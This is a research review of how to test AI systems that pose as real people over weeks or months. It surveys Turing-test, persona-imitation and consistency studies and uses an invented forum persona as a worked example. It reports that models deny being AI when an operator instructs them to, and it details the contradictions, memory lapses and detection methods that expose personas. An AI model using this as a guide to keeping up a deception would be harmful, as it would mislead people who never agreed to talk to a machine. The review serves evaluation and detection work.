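# Evaluating Sustained Human Impersonation by AI over Weeks and Months

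## What sustained impersonation is and what a test of it must cover

Sustained impersonation means using an AI system to present a persona as a real person, over weeks or months, to people who have not been told that an AI is writing. The persona consists of a name, a history, opinions, habits and a writing style. The people on the other end may be matches on a dating app, members of a hobby forum, or colleagues who have only met online.

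Tests of whether a machine can pass for a person go back to 1950, when Alan Turing proposed a game in which a judge exchanges written messages with a human and a machine and tries to tell them apart. Modern versions last minutes. Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, a conceptual paper on AI copies of people, knew of no published work in which judges interacted with such a copy for weeks or months to see when they would detect it. The longest controlled study of an undisclosed AI partner so far, *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), lasted seven days. Claims about impersonation over months therefore rely on extrapolation from short tests or on records of real operations, which were not designed as experiments.

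### Models, agents and scaffolds

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a plausible continuation of it. The model itself keeps nothing from one reply to the next, so for each reply it uses whatever text the surrounding software supplies, up to a limit called the context window. That text usually begins with a system prompt, a standing instruction from the operator (the person or group that sets up and runs the system) that the person chatting does not see.

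A model on its own answers and then waits, while an agent pursues a goal through many steps. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes agents by a loop in which the system acts, observes the outcome and adapts what it does next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "scaffolding" to mean an agent's tools, such as memory and a web browser, and the code that connects them to the model. An impersonator's scaffold is the software that gives the model memory, timing, tools and the ability to start a conversation.

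Much of what a contact would notice over three months depends on that software. When old messages no longer fit in the context window, or cost too much to keep there, the scaffold may store a shortened version, and *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026) points out that compression can remove critical facts. If a persona forgets a friend's operation, the cause may be a bad summary rather than a bad model. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues more generally that an agent's behaviour can't simply be inferred from the bare model's answers, because the two differ in inputs, outputs, interactions and internal processing, though it acknowledges that its evidence is preliminary. Still, a test result that names the model but not the scaffold leaves out part of the system tested.

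### The five parts of the definition

The definition has five parts: a persona, an audience that does not know the persona is an AI, a period of time, a degree of independence from human helpers, and a purpose.

The persona can be invented or copied from a real person. Brunet distinguishes generic human-likeness from fidelity to a particular person. An invented persona needs only human-likeness, but a copied one must also convince people who know the original, so it matters a great deal whether the judge is a stranger or a spouse.

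An audience "does not know" if nobody has told it in a way that reached it. A label in small type under a chat box is doubtful, since people stop noticing such labels, as Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure By Design*, point out. Not knowing is also compatible with suspecting. A contact may wonder for a month and never ask. *RealityTest* (2026), a benchmark from the UK AI Security Institute, sorted 356 reports from people unsure whether they were dealing with a machine. Of these, 302 concerned services such as customer support, where company and customer want roughly the same thing. Another 47 concerned deception in dating, financial scams and social media, and seven concerned companion apps whose users knew at the outset. Sustained impersonation belongs mainly with the 47. (The researchers searched Reddit for scam and dating stories on purpose, so the proportions are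 no guide to how common each kind is.)

The length of a test can be measured in exchanges or in calendar time, and testers easily confuse the two. Brunet argues that ten exchanges over six months and ten thousand in a week are different tests, because a large number of exchanges exposes contradictions, while a long period exposes a persona in whose life nothing ever happens. This is a reasonable conjecture, and if it is right, a tester cannot replace three months of testing with a weekend of heavier chat.

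Independence is the share of the work that the system does without people. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes independence in its definition of an agent, a system that works with little to no human oversight. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats it as a design choice separate from ability. It defines five levels by the user's role, which goes from directing everything to working alongside the agent, giving advice, approving its actions and, at the highest level, only watching. A very capable agent can be at the lowest level if it must ask before each step. Separating independence from ability suits impersonation better, because an operator may leave small talk to the system and personally write the few important messages.

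How hard the test is depends on the persona's purpose. A persona that has to ask people for money, a vote or a password invites scrutiny by asking, whereas one that needs nothing from anyone only has to avoid attention. Researchers who run an undisclosed account to study detection are also practising sustained impersonation, even though their purpose isn't harmful.

### What falls outside

Conversations with openly artificial companions can continue for as long as any impersonation would need to. Tait (2026), in *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here's what they said about their partners*, describes a software engineer who had spent 18 months with "Lani", a persona running on a platform he wrote himself. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), 22 participants talked with a chatbot named Day for a month. All of these people knew they were talking to an AI, as does anyone who asks a chatbot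 to play a detective or a job interviewer. Gausen and colleagues observe that consented role-play and impersonation draw on the same abilities, including a consistent personality and natural conversation. Companions can therefore provide evidence about memory and continuity over long periods, but almost none about detection, because their users already knew they were artificial and had good reason to forgive mistakes.

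Someone who uses AI to polish their messages also falls outside the definition of sustained impersonation. That person exists, remembers the last date, and decides what to send. The AI supplies wording, but the recipient has still been writing to a human, even if they feel cheated when they find out.

A large number of accounts is not, by itself, evidence of sustained impersonation, because accounts that only repeat slogans have no real persona. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, contrast older networks, which gained visibility through repetition and rigid scripts, with "swarms" of AI-controlled agents that keep persistent identities and memories. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) describes a category between automated botnets and swarms, in which accounts have distinct identities but people still largely direct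 them. It adds that nobody has yet proved that fully autonomous swarms are widely deployed.

### Three hard cases

Anthropic's *Countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a network of dating apps in which a model proposed three replies and a paid worker tapped one. The profile belonged to a real person who could appear on a video call. By the definition, this is a low-independence case, and a tester should record it as a joint performance of worker and model. To find out how much the worker contributes, a tester could send the top suggestion automatically and see whether contacts behave differently. If they do not, the AI system is doing the impersonation in text, and the worker is there for the video calls.

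An AI-generated influencer who posts pictures and captions for a year without ever answering anyone meets the definition if followers believe she exists, but this is a limited form of impersonation. The account has to keep a face and a biography consistent, but it never has to remember another person's troubles or handle an unexpected question, and a human team may choose every post. Its success is therefore little evidence of the abilities that conversation requires. The test becomes harder once the account begins replying to private messages, because it then needs those abilities.

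Whether an assistant that answers in its owner's name is impersonating them depends on what it replicates. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes tools customised for an owner from agents that replicate the owner's voice and reasoning. An assistant that books a table and signs as an assistant impersonates nobody, but one that chats with the owner's friends as the owner does, even if the owner consents, because the friends don't know they are talking to an AI. *Is TikTok AI Impersonating People Without Consent?* (Miraflor, 2026) reports on a woman who thought she was chatting with a friend on TikTok and then learned that an AI had been answering. A single chat like that is impersonation, but it would have to continue for weeks to count as sustained, and the friends would be unusually demanding judges. By comparison, the rounds in the experiment by Wellyanto and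 colleagues lasted ten minutes at most.

### Capability and willingness

A system can fail to pass as human because it is unable or unwilling to keep up the persona. Capability is what the system could do if it tried. Willingness covers whether it accepts the role at all and whether it denies being an AI when asked. A disclosure is a truthful statement by the system that it is an AI. If a disclosure ends the impersonation on day two, the test doesn't show how well the system could have kept up the persona on day sixty.

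Gausen and colleagues measured willingness by asking six text models direct questions about AI identity. They counted "Are you a human?" as a question about identity and "Are you my girlfriend?" as one about a role, which a system can play without lying about what it is. Under an ordinary assistant prompt, most models disclosed that they were AI almost every time. When the prompt assigned only a name, sex and age, the disclosure rate fell to under 50% in most models. When it explicitly told them to hide the truth, the rate fell below 1.5% in all six.

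Other studies found effects in the same direction. In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025), sixteen open-weight models acknowledged being AI in at least 99.8% of responses under neutral instructions, but in only 36.2% when playing professionals such as a neurosurgeon. In *RealityTest*, one sentence of instruction cut Claude Opus 4.6's disclosure rate from close to 90% to below 5%. Some of the models in these studies date back to 2024, and newer ones may disclose more reliably under such instructions. But an operator can choose among models, so the most compliant one that is good enough for the job matters most, and an average is a poor guide to how it will behave.

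Disclosure on request also protects only people who ask. *RealityTest* asked people what they would write next to find out whether they were talking to a machine. They asked directly in only 31% of the replies, and the rate was lowest in the deception scenarios. The researchers suggest that in dating, people fear offending a real match.

A test should therefore report capability and willingness separately. To measure capability, testers need a system performing as well as it can, which may require an authorised version without the usual refusals. Willingness should be measured on the product as released to the public. A single combined score could fall because the developer made the model more honest, then rise again as soon as someone found a way around that.

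### What a test can score, with an invented account

In a hypothetical case, an AI system poses as Joanne Pruitt, a made-up 46-year-old bookkeeper in Dayton, Ohio, who restores old sewing machines. It opens her account on a restorers' forum on 1 March and runs it for 90 days, in contact with twelve members. Three of them, Walt, Denise and Carol, exchange private messages with her most days, and Carol lives twenty minutes from Dayton. The operator wants the forum to make Joanne a moderator.

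A tester can score this account at five sizes:

| Unit | What the scorer asks | In Joanne's case |
|---|---|---|
| Message | Does this text read as human? | One reply about a jammed bobbin |
| Conversation | Does the partner take the writer for human at the end of one sitting? | An evening's chat with Walt |
| Relationship | Does one contact still believe in the persona after weeks, and how far does the trust go? | Everything between Joanne and Walt |
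| Account | Does the persona hold across all contacts and public posts? | All twelve members, plus the forum |
| Network | Can anyone link several personas to one operator? | Joanne and any other accounts the operator runs |

*A Diagnostic Framework for AI Agent Behavior* (2026) draws a similar line between one response, which is evidence about a model, and behaviour that unfolds over time. Scores at one scale do not carry over to the next. Exposure here means that a contact concludes Joanne is an AI and acts on it. If each contact who has not yet exposed her has a 1% chance of doing so in any week, any one relationship has about an 88% chance of surviving ninety days, or nearly 13 weeks (0.99 multiplied by itself for each week). The chance that all twelve relationships survive is about 21%, so the same system looks strong when scored by relationship and weak when scored by account. The 1%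 is made up, and the calculation assumes that contacts judge independently, which forum members who talk to each other do not. At the network level, Joanne could be detected even if she made no mistakes, because her activity might look too much like another account's. Detectors of coordinated campaigns generally look for suspicious similarity between accounts, as Schroeder and colleagues explain.

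A skilled stranger who talks with Joanne for an hour on day 10 can find out whether she writes like a person, knows her sewing machines and can handle a blunt question about being a bot. That hour would miss the problems that come later. On day 6 the system told Walt that Joanne's sister taught her to sew, but on day 41 it tells Denise that Joanne was an only child. Denise mentions on day 19 that she will have a biopsy on day 30, and a friend would ask how it went. On day 47 a storm cuts the power across Dayton while Joanne keeps posting cheerfully. On day 66 Carol suggests meeting for coffee, which the system cannot do.

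Moving the hour-long conversation to day 80 would not help much, because a stranger doesn't know what Walt heard in the first week. Someone reading the complete logs would immediately spot the contradiction about the sister, but Walt and Denise may never compare notes, so contradictions in the logs and exposures need separate counts. If the operator took over the keyboard on day 66 to put Carol off, no conversation with Joanne, however long, would show it, so a tester would need the scaffold's record of who wrote each message.

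## Being taken for a human, or for a particular person, in one conversation

Almost all the controlled evidence on AI impersonation comes from single conversations with judges who know that a machine may be present. The standard design is the three-party Turing test, which follows Turing's original game. The judge, called the interrogator, chats with two witnesses at once, one human and one machine, and then decides which is human.

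In the simpler two-party version, the interrogator talks to one witness and decides whether it is human. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) describes a public game of this kind in which more than 1.5 million people held two-minute chats and recognised bots only 60% of the time. Two-party chats are closer to ordinary life online, but their scores are harder to interpret, because an interrogator who takes everyone for human would pass every machine. With two witnesses, the interrogator knows that exactly one is a machine and can compare them.

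### The five-minute test

For *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator used a split-screen messaging app. Messages could have up to 300 characters, and the software delayed the AI's replies according to their length so that their speed would not give the AI away. Rounds lasted up to five minutes, and a typical conversation had about eight messages.

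The AI witnesses were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. ELIZA served as a check that interrogators could catch a weak machine. Some of the language models received only background on the game and a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also received a persona, a young introvert who knew internet culture and used slang. The pass rate is the share of games in which the interrogator picked the AI as the human.

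| AI witness | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's pass rate. Without it, the model did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. Jones and Bergen chose this persona and these models after trying five prompts and seven models, so the top figures describe a tuned system, which is the right thing to measure when asking what an operator could achieve.

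The students were harder to fool than the Prolific participants. Jones and Bergen suggest that common ground helped the students, who could ask about campus lunch spots and the latest slang. Neither knowledge of language models nor frequent chatbot use consistently predicted accuracy.

### How an AI can beat a real person

If interrogators could not tell the AI from the human, they would be guessing, and the AI would win about half its games. The human baseline in this design is the share of games the AI loses. Humans won 77% of their games against ELIZA but only 27% against GPT-4.5 with its persona, so interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human in 73% of its games.

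This can happen because interrogators can't directly observe whether a witness is human, so they compare each witness with their ideas of how people and AI write. Human witnesses vary, and some are curt, formal or dull. An AI that always plays a character close to what the interrogator expects of a person will seem more human than many of them. The reasons interrogators gave fit this explanation, since they cited style, such as a typo, much more often than knowledge or reasoning. Some picked ELIZA as the human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude.

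An AI with a 73% pass rate can still be distinguished from a human. Anyone who knew about the pattern could pick the witness who seemed less human as the human and be right 73% of the time. Software can also find differences that people miss. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) gave 557 pairs of conversations from the same experiment to automatic judges. The human interrogators had been right about 55% of these pairs, while GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI text, was right about 89%. Language models acting as judges were easier to mislead than GPTZero. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 96% of the time when the AI witness had no persona but only 59% when it had one, while GPTZero's accuracy barely changed. An AI that fools the members of a forum may therefore still be detected by the forum's software. However, the best automatic judges are newer than the models they detected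 and may have seen similar text in training, so they might do worse against current models.

Some of the signs people use to recognise a human are now misleading. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) ran a three-party test of GPT-5.2 in Finnish with 36 participants. They had predicted that judges would beat chance, because models see relatively little Finnish in training and everyday Finnish differs markedly from the formal language. Of the final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. Judges also gave a verdict after each question, and in 23 of these they cited colloquial language as a sign of a human. Only two of the 23 were right and 15 were wrong, mostly because the model had written the colloquial answer and the person the more formal one. With so few participants, the final verdicts don't rule out a moderate ability to tell the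 difference. A rough 95% interval calculated from the published figures extends to an accuracy of about two-thirds.

The Finnish test also gives evidence on how much human help a model needs to pass as human. Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, quotes Bergen as saying that models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so. Segersven and Henttonen had GPT-5.2 write its own role description and added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answers. It still passed, although that instruction removed one clue that judges might have used.

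### Longer conversations

Jones and Bergen repeated their test with 205 new Prolific participants and rounds of exactly 15 minutes. The median conversation had 22 messages. They replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn, with GPT-5 and kept the same persona. Participants took GPT-5 for the human in 59% of games, Llama in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. Both language models still passed the test, though GPT-5's lead over the human witnesses was only just statistically significant.

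Llama is the only language model that appears in both versions. Among Prolific participants, its pass rate was 65% in the five-minute games and 56% in the 15-minute games. With about 140 to 150 games in each group, the nine-point gap could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.11 in a simple comparison). ELIZA's rate also dropped, from 27% to 17%, so judges may have gained a little from the extra time. But within the 15-minute games, judges were not more accurate when more messages were exchanged. Hager and colleagues also found no simple relation between conversation length and the accuracy of either human or automatic judges.

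The Finnish games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes but contained very little conversation. Participants had to answer another person's questions while they judged, and the median judge asked only five questions. Only nine of the 178 verdicts on individual questions relied mainly on how an answer fitted with earlier ones, and those nine were no more accurate than chance.

Wu, Wu and Zhao (2024), in *X-TURING*, tried to reach much longer conversations without exhausting the participants. They also made the format more natural. Most Turing tests make each side wait for a reply, while people who text each other often send three messages in a row or interrupt. Their "burst" format allowed both. The models imitated a real person's chat style, using 100 turns of that person's messages as a guide. A turn here means one side's message or burst of messages plus the reply. Then 236 volunteers read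 pairs of transcripts and tried to identify which one contained the machine. Averaged over burst and one-at-a-time chats, the pass rates fell steeply:

| Model | 3 turns | 10 turns | 110 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 52% | 39% | 13% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 52% | 32% | 7% |
| Qwen-110B | 45% | 23% | 1% |

For the 110-turn test, however, the model had written the first 100 turns itself, playing both sides. It then chatted with a person for ten more turns, and the judges assessed only those ten, so the drop between 10 and 110 turns can't be due to judges seeing more of the conversation. The model's writing had changed after a long stretch of its own text. In one-at-a-time chats, Claude 3 Sonnet's messages were about two words longer than the target person's at three turns and 17 words longer at 110. This change is an early example of persona drift, the gradual loss of a persona's traits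 as an interaction lengthens.

These models date from 2023 and 2024, and a real contact would have steered the conversation in ways that a model talking to itself does not. The figures therefore don't indicate how a current system would do after 110 turns with a person. But they show that a long test has to distinguish failures caused by the judge learning more from failures caused by the writing getting worse.

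### Imitating a particular person

Testing an imitation of a particular person properly requires judges who know that person. In *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) built AI imitations of 12 people. They asked 114 participants, from acquaintances to close family, to chat for three minutes with either the real person or an imitation. Each chat began with a set topic. Some topics, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, mainly tested style, and others, such as a favourite holiday, required personal knowledge. Participants then rated their partner on a seven-point scale from "definitely AI" to "definitely human".

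The researchers compared prompted models, which received a sample of the target's messages to imitate, with fine-tuned models, which were trained further on the target's messages. All the prompted models and most of the fine-tuned ones could also search a memory built from the target's message history.

| Partner | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted, with memory | 5% |
| o1, prompted, with memory | 13% |
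| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted, with memory | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on 500 examples, with memory | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on the full history, no memory | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on the full history, with memory | 44% |
| The real person | 71% |

The fine-tuned Llama is a small model, far less capable in general than the prompted models, which wrote too politely and enthusiastically to sound like anyone's friend. Adding memory raised the pass rate by two points, well within the margin of error. But it made the imitation more convincing on personal topics, where the average rating rose from 3.5 to 4.2 out of seven. On style topics the rating fell slightly, because the model sometimes forced remembered details into the chat.

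People who knew the target took the real person for a machine in 29% of chats (last row of the table), so the best imitation's 44% should be compared with 71%, not 100%. It also can't be compared directly with the larger Llama's 56% in the three-party test, because a perfect imitation would be expected to score 50% there.

Texting often with the target helped judges detect the AI more than being close to the target did. Even friends and siblings struggled if they rarely exchanged messages with the target. Questions about the present worked well, such as what had happened at a recent sports event or what the weather was like where the partner was, but asking "Are you AI?" did not. The models had no access to current information, so adding web search would remove part of this weakness. Most of the judges were computer science students in their early twenties, and Shi and colleagues suspect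 that a more typical group would be easier to fool.

In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had much more material about one person, a volunteer who contributed 72,652 private messages spanning ten years. They imitated the volunteer with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in five configurations that combined fine-tuning with ways of retrieving old messages. For each of 60 questions, half about daily life and half about opinions, judges saw the volunteer's own answer mixed in with the five imitations and ranked all six by how plausibly they came from the volunteer. Seven judges had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years, and the other five were strangers who had read a short profile.

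The strangers ranked some of the imitations above the volunteer's real answers, and for one configuration the difference was highly significant. The friends put the real answers first more often than any imitation. Both groups did the same task, so the friends probably judged differently because they knew the volunteer. The study covers only one volunteer, twelve judges and single replies, not conversations, but it is the most direct comparison so far between passing as a human and passing as a particular person. The imitations' overlap with the volunteer's real wording increased as the researchers added older messages, up to about eight years' worth, and then levelled off, which suggests that more data helps only up to a point. Very old messages may no longer resemble how someone writes today.

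*TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses many more people but no acquaintances. The benchmark draws on Chinese social media posts, Telegram messages and characters from novels. In one task, a model reads a person's history and picks the reply that person really gave from four options. Claude Sonnet 4 chose correctly 76% of the time, against 25% for guessing. In another, the model writes its own reply, and GPT-5 picks the reply that best fits the person from among the model's and three distractors. GPT-5 picked the best model's reply 48.5% of the time. Models are evidently better at recognising how someone would answer than at answering as they would. They were best at vocabulary and opinions, and worst at tone and at recalling facts about the person.

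Du and colleagues conclude that models remain considerably below human performance, but their human comparison consists of only 50 multiple-choice questions about social media posts. GPT-5 scored 60% and a majority vote of three annotators scored 66%, a difference of three questions. The annotators also knew the people only from written histories, so the comparison doesn't show whether an imitation would fool someone's friends.

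Copying a real person is often harder than inventing one, because the person's friends can tell when a detail is wrong. If Joanne Pruitt, the invented bookkeeper from Dayton, tells the forum that her sister taught her to sew, that is true as long as she never contradicts it. Nobody can object that she doesn't sound like herself, because nobody has met her before. A real person's friends remember the holidays they took together and know thousands of other facts and habits, many of which never appeared in a message that a model could learn from.

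Copying a real person has one advantage that these experiments remove. People tend to trust a message from a friend's account, and few begin by asking whether someone has replaced their friend. Participants in *IMPersona* knew that this was possible. For a single urgent request from a stolen account, copying a real person may well be easier than inventing a stranger and gaining the target's trust. Over weeks of contact, what friends know about the real person probably matters more than this initial trust.

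### From fifteen minutes to three months

Someone who reads that GPT-5 passed a 15-minute test might conclude that it could keep up a persona for three months. That conclusion needs at least five premises:

1. Judges in the short test could not tell the system from a person.
2. Ordinary contacts are no better at noticing an AI than those judges.
3. The system writes as convincingly in the third month as in the first 15 minutes.
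4. A long relationship doesn't create ways of failing that a short chat lacks.
5. Private text chats with one person are enough to represent the relationship.

There is good evidence that lay judges reading text could not tell an AI from a human, but multiplying the pass rate week by week doesn't forecast how long an impersonation would last. The three-party test makes the judge choose which of two witnesses is human, so even a perfect imitation would lose half the time. Over thirteen weekly tests, it would have a one in 8,192 chance of passing every time, and so would a real person. The test doesn't measure the hazard that a forecast needs, which is the chance that a contact exposes the persona in the next week if nobody has done so yet.

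**Contacts are no better than judges at detecting an AI, and at the start they are probably worse.** An interrogator who knows that one of two witnesses is a machine starts with a 50% chance for each, whereas a forum member might put the chance that another member is a machine at 1%. If both notice a clue that is ten times as likely to come from a machine as from a person, the interrogator should be 91% sure that it came from a machine, and the forum member only 9%. Hager and colleagues point out that interrogators often ask questions designed to catch an AI, so test transcripts may contain more evidence than ordinary chats, although they did not measure the difference.

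The interrogators made limited use of their advantage, however. Of Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, 61% included small talk, and only 19% included a direct question about being human. Interrogators did best when they typed something bizarre or tried to override the AI's instructions, but few did either. They also had little reason to care about the answer and nobody to consult. A contact whom Joanne has asked for a loan has weeks, and can search online and ask friends. The premise is plausible for a first conversation but doubtful once a contact has a reason to check. Jones and Bergen propose tests with expert judges, rewards for accuracy and practice with feedback, which would show how much better a motivated person can get.

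X-Turing found that older models became much less convincing over 110 turns with an artificial conversation history. Newer models still passed after 15 minutes with a person. Neither test ran into a second day, so neither shows whether the writing stays convincing over weeks or months. A 15-minute chat also fits entirely in the context window, so passing that test gives no evidence about whether the scaffold's memory works.

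The premise that length creates no new ways to fail is the weakest, because each new message can contradict any earlier one. In the 15-minute test, an AI witness sent the interrogator about 11 messages, which makes 55 pairs that could contradict each other. If Joanne sends Walt 20 messages a day for 90 days, she sends 1,800, which makes about 1.6 million pairs. That is roughly 160 times as many messages but 29,000 times as many pairs, so a short test contains almost none of these opportunities for contradiction. The risk grows far more slowly than the number of pairs, though, because most pairs concern unrelated things and Walt will forget much of what he reads.

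Walt also stops being a stranger. By the third month he knows Joanne's opinions and her way of joking, and Guo and colleagues found that friends recognised the real person's answers where strangers did not. The comparison is imperfect because Walt has known only the Joanne the system wrote, so he can notice only when she departs from her earlier self. He may also have grown fond of her and begun to excuse her slips, so it isn't obvious that familiarity makes exposure more likely overall.

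**Passing as human in private text doesn't show that a system could pass by voice or in a group.** Over three months, somebody will probably suggest a phone call. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a study of systems that converse by voice, human judges classified 73% of dialogues correctly, much better than the near-chance results in text, though voice systems may have improved since. Di Maio and colleagues tested groups by putting people and language models together in rooms of four for three minutes and asking everyone to identify the humans. People sometimes mistook models for humans, but three minutes is too short for members to compare what a persona has told each of them, as Walt and Denise could.

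Failing a Turing test doesn't prove that a model can't sustain an impersonation, either. A model that loses to a real person side by side may still convince a forum member who has no one to compare it with and has never considered that Joanne might be a machine. Even without a persona, GPT-4.5 was judged to be the human in 36% of its games against a real person. A developer who took a failed test as proof would again be assuming that contacts judge as test judges do, and this time the error would be to underestimate the risk.

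## Staying the same person: how consistency is scored

Over three months, a persona can fail in two ways that a short chat barely tests. It can contradict itself, as when Joanne Pruitt, the invented bookkeeper, mentions a sister on day 6 and says she is an only child on day 41. Its personality can also fade, so that the dry, chatty woman Walt met in March writes like a help page by May. Researchers use "consistency" to mean avoiding either problem, but they measure the two differently, and a system can do well on one and badly on the other.

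### Three kinds of consistency

The test in *PICON* (Kim, Im and colleagues, 2026) takes its method from a declassified 1954 CIA report on how the Hungarian secret police exposed false identities. Interrogators asked follow-up questions that built on earlier answers, confronted suspects with facts from elsewhere, and had them tell the same story repeatedly. Kim and colleagues match each technique to a kind of consistency:

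- **Internal consistency** means that nothing the persona claims conflicts with its own earlier claims. Joanne's sister breaks it.
- **External consistency** means that the persona's claims agree with facts about the world. Joanne would break it by naming a Dayton college that doesn't exist.
- **Retest consistency** means that the persona gives the same answer when someone asks the same question again.

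A changed answer on a retest is usually also an internal contradiction. Testers score it separately because they repeat the question on purpose, while ordinary conversation may never return to the subject.

### An hour of questions

A PICon session starts with ten questions about basics such as birth year, job and children. A language model then asks 40 more, each based on what the persona has already said. If the persona claims to have taught at a university, the questioner may ask for the exact course code. Another model picks out claims that a web search could check, and the questioner looks them up. At the end the questioner repeats the ten opening questions, and a third model reads the whole record and marks the contradictions. People take 40 to 60 minutes to answer the 50 questions.

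The questions form a chain because a persona can answer unrelated questions by looking up each answer in its profile. Follow-up questions make it reason from details it has just made up. One persona gave its spouse's name, later said this spouse had died in 2004, and later still dated the marriage to 2018. These statements contradict each other only when all three are taken together.

Kim and colleagues tested eight groups of ten personas. In five groups, Gemini 3 Flash played the personas using a written profile or a store of background material. These groups included personas based on *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of survey answers from 2,058 real people, and descriptive personas by Li and colleagues. Two groups, OpenCharacter and Consistent LLM, used models that their developers had fine-tuned to hold a persona. The last group came from Character.ai, a commercial role-play service, and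 imitated public figures. For comparison, 63 people, responding as themselves, answered the same kind of questions.

The internal score is the harmonic mean of two shares: answers that don't contradict anything the persona said earlier, and answers that address the question. The harmonic mean is low if either share is low, so a persona can't score well by dodging questions. The external score similarly combines how often the persona's claims hold up when checked with how often it makes claims that can be checked.

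| Group | Free of contradiction | Real answers | Internal | External | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| Nemotron | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Human Simulacra | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Character.ai | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| DeepPersona | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.89 |
| Li and colleagues' personas | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
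| *Twin-2K-500* | 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.95 |
| Consistent LLM | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| OpenCharacter | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that no group matched people overall, which is true of the three scores taken together, but some personas did better than people on single measures. Character.ai had the highest external score because it offered so many checkable facts, and two groups repeated their answers more reliably than people did. Five of the eight groups contradicted themselves in fewer turns than people, but most of them avoided the question or wrote something irrelevant instead of giving real answers.

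The contradiction rate is probably a better guide than the combined score to whether Joanne would pass as human. Someone who dodges a third of the questions in an interrogation looks suspicious, but nobody on a sewing forum asks 50 linked questions in an hour, and a member who changes the subject now and then doesn't stand out.

The external score also covers less than its name suggests. Kim and colleagues check whether a school exists, but not whether the persona works there, because they leave out claims about the speaker. Joanne would pass if she said she worked at a real Dayton accounting firm that had never employed her.

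The retest is easy because the earlier answers are still in the model's context. When Kim and colleagues started a fresh session instead, agreement with the first session ranged from 31% for Consistent LLM to 92% for DeepPersona. They also pressed one persona from each group on a single subject for a whole session. Some became vague, while others invented details that weren't in their profiles and then contradicted those details.

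### Steady descriptions, fading behaviour

PICon does not score how a persona talks, because people's tone varies with the setting and their preferences often seem to conflict. Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) studied this side of consistency in *Stable Personas*, telling seven models to play people with strong, moderate or mild signs of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Distracted, disorganised behaviour is far from how these models normally write, and psychologists have a standard questionnaire for it, with one form for the person and another for an observer.

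The researchers first ran 3,473 separate single-reply conversations. The model described a typical workday in character and then filled in the questionnaire about itself. Three language models rated the description without seeing the persona's instructions. Scores ran from 0 to 36, and repeated runs of the same strong or moderate persona typically differed from their average by three or four points. Rewording the instructions made little difference. A scaffold that restarts the model every morning should therefore get roughly the same character each time.

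They then ran 1,370 conversations of 18 turns with a neutral partner who asked simple questions, and measured the persona along the way.

| Persona | Who rates it | Turn 6 | Turn 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong ADHD signs | The persona itself | 28.2 | 28.4 |
| Strong ADHD signs | Observers | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| Moderate ADHD signs | The persona itself | 16.8 | 16.8 |
| Moderate ADHD signs | Observers | 13.2 | 10.8 |

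The personas described themselves the same way throughout, while observers saw about a fifth of the behaviour disappear. The results probably differ because a questionnaire item names the trait, so the model only has to match it to the persona's description, which is still in its context. In conversation, the model has to produce the trait unprompted while responding to something else. Asking Joanne on day 80 whether she is scatterbrained would show little about whether she still writes like a scatterbrained person.

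Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues list other possible reasons for the decline. The topic may have moved away from anything that would bring out the behaviour, the neutral listener may have given the speaker little to react to, and observers may have judged a long transcript differently from a short one. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by largely the same group, makes the last explanation less likely. Observers rated each three-turn stretch separately, and the behaviour still faded in open conversation. When the partner instead kept asking about set situations, such as lessons and homework, the decline shrank by up to 97%. The questions may have reminded the model of its role or given it more occasions to show it, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

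### A hundred rounds

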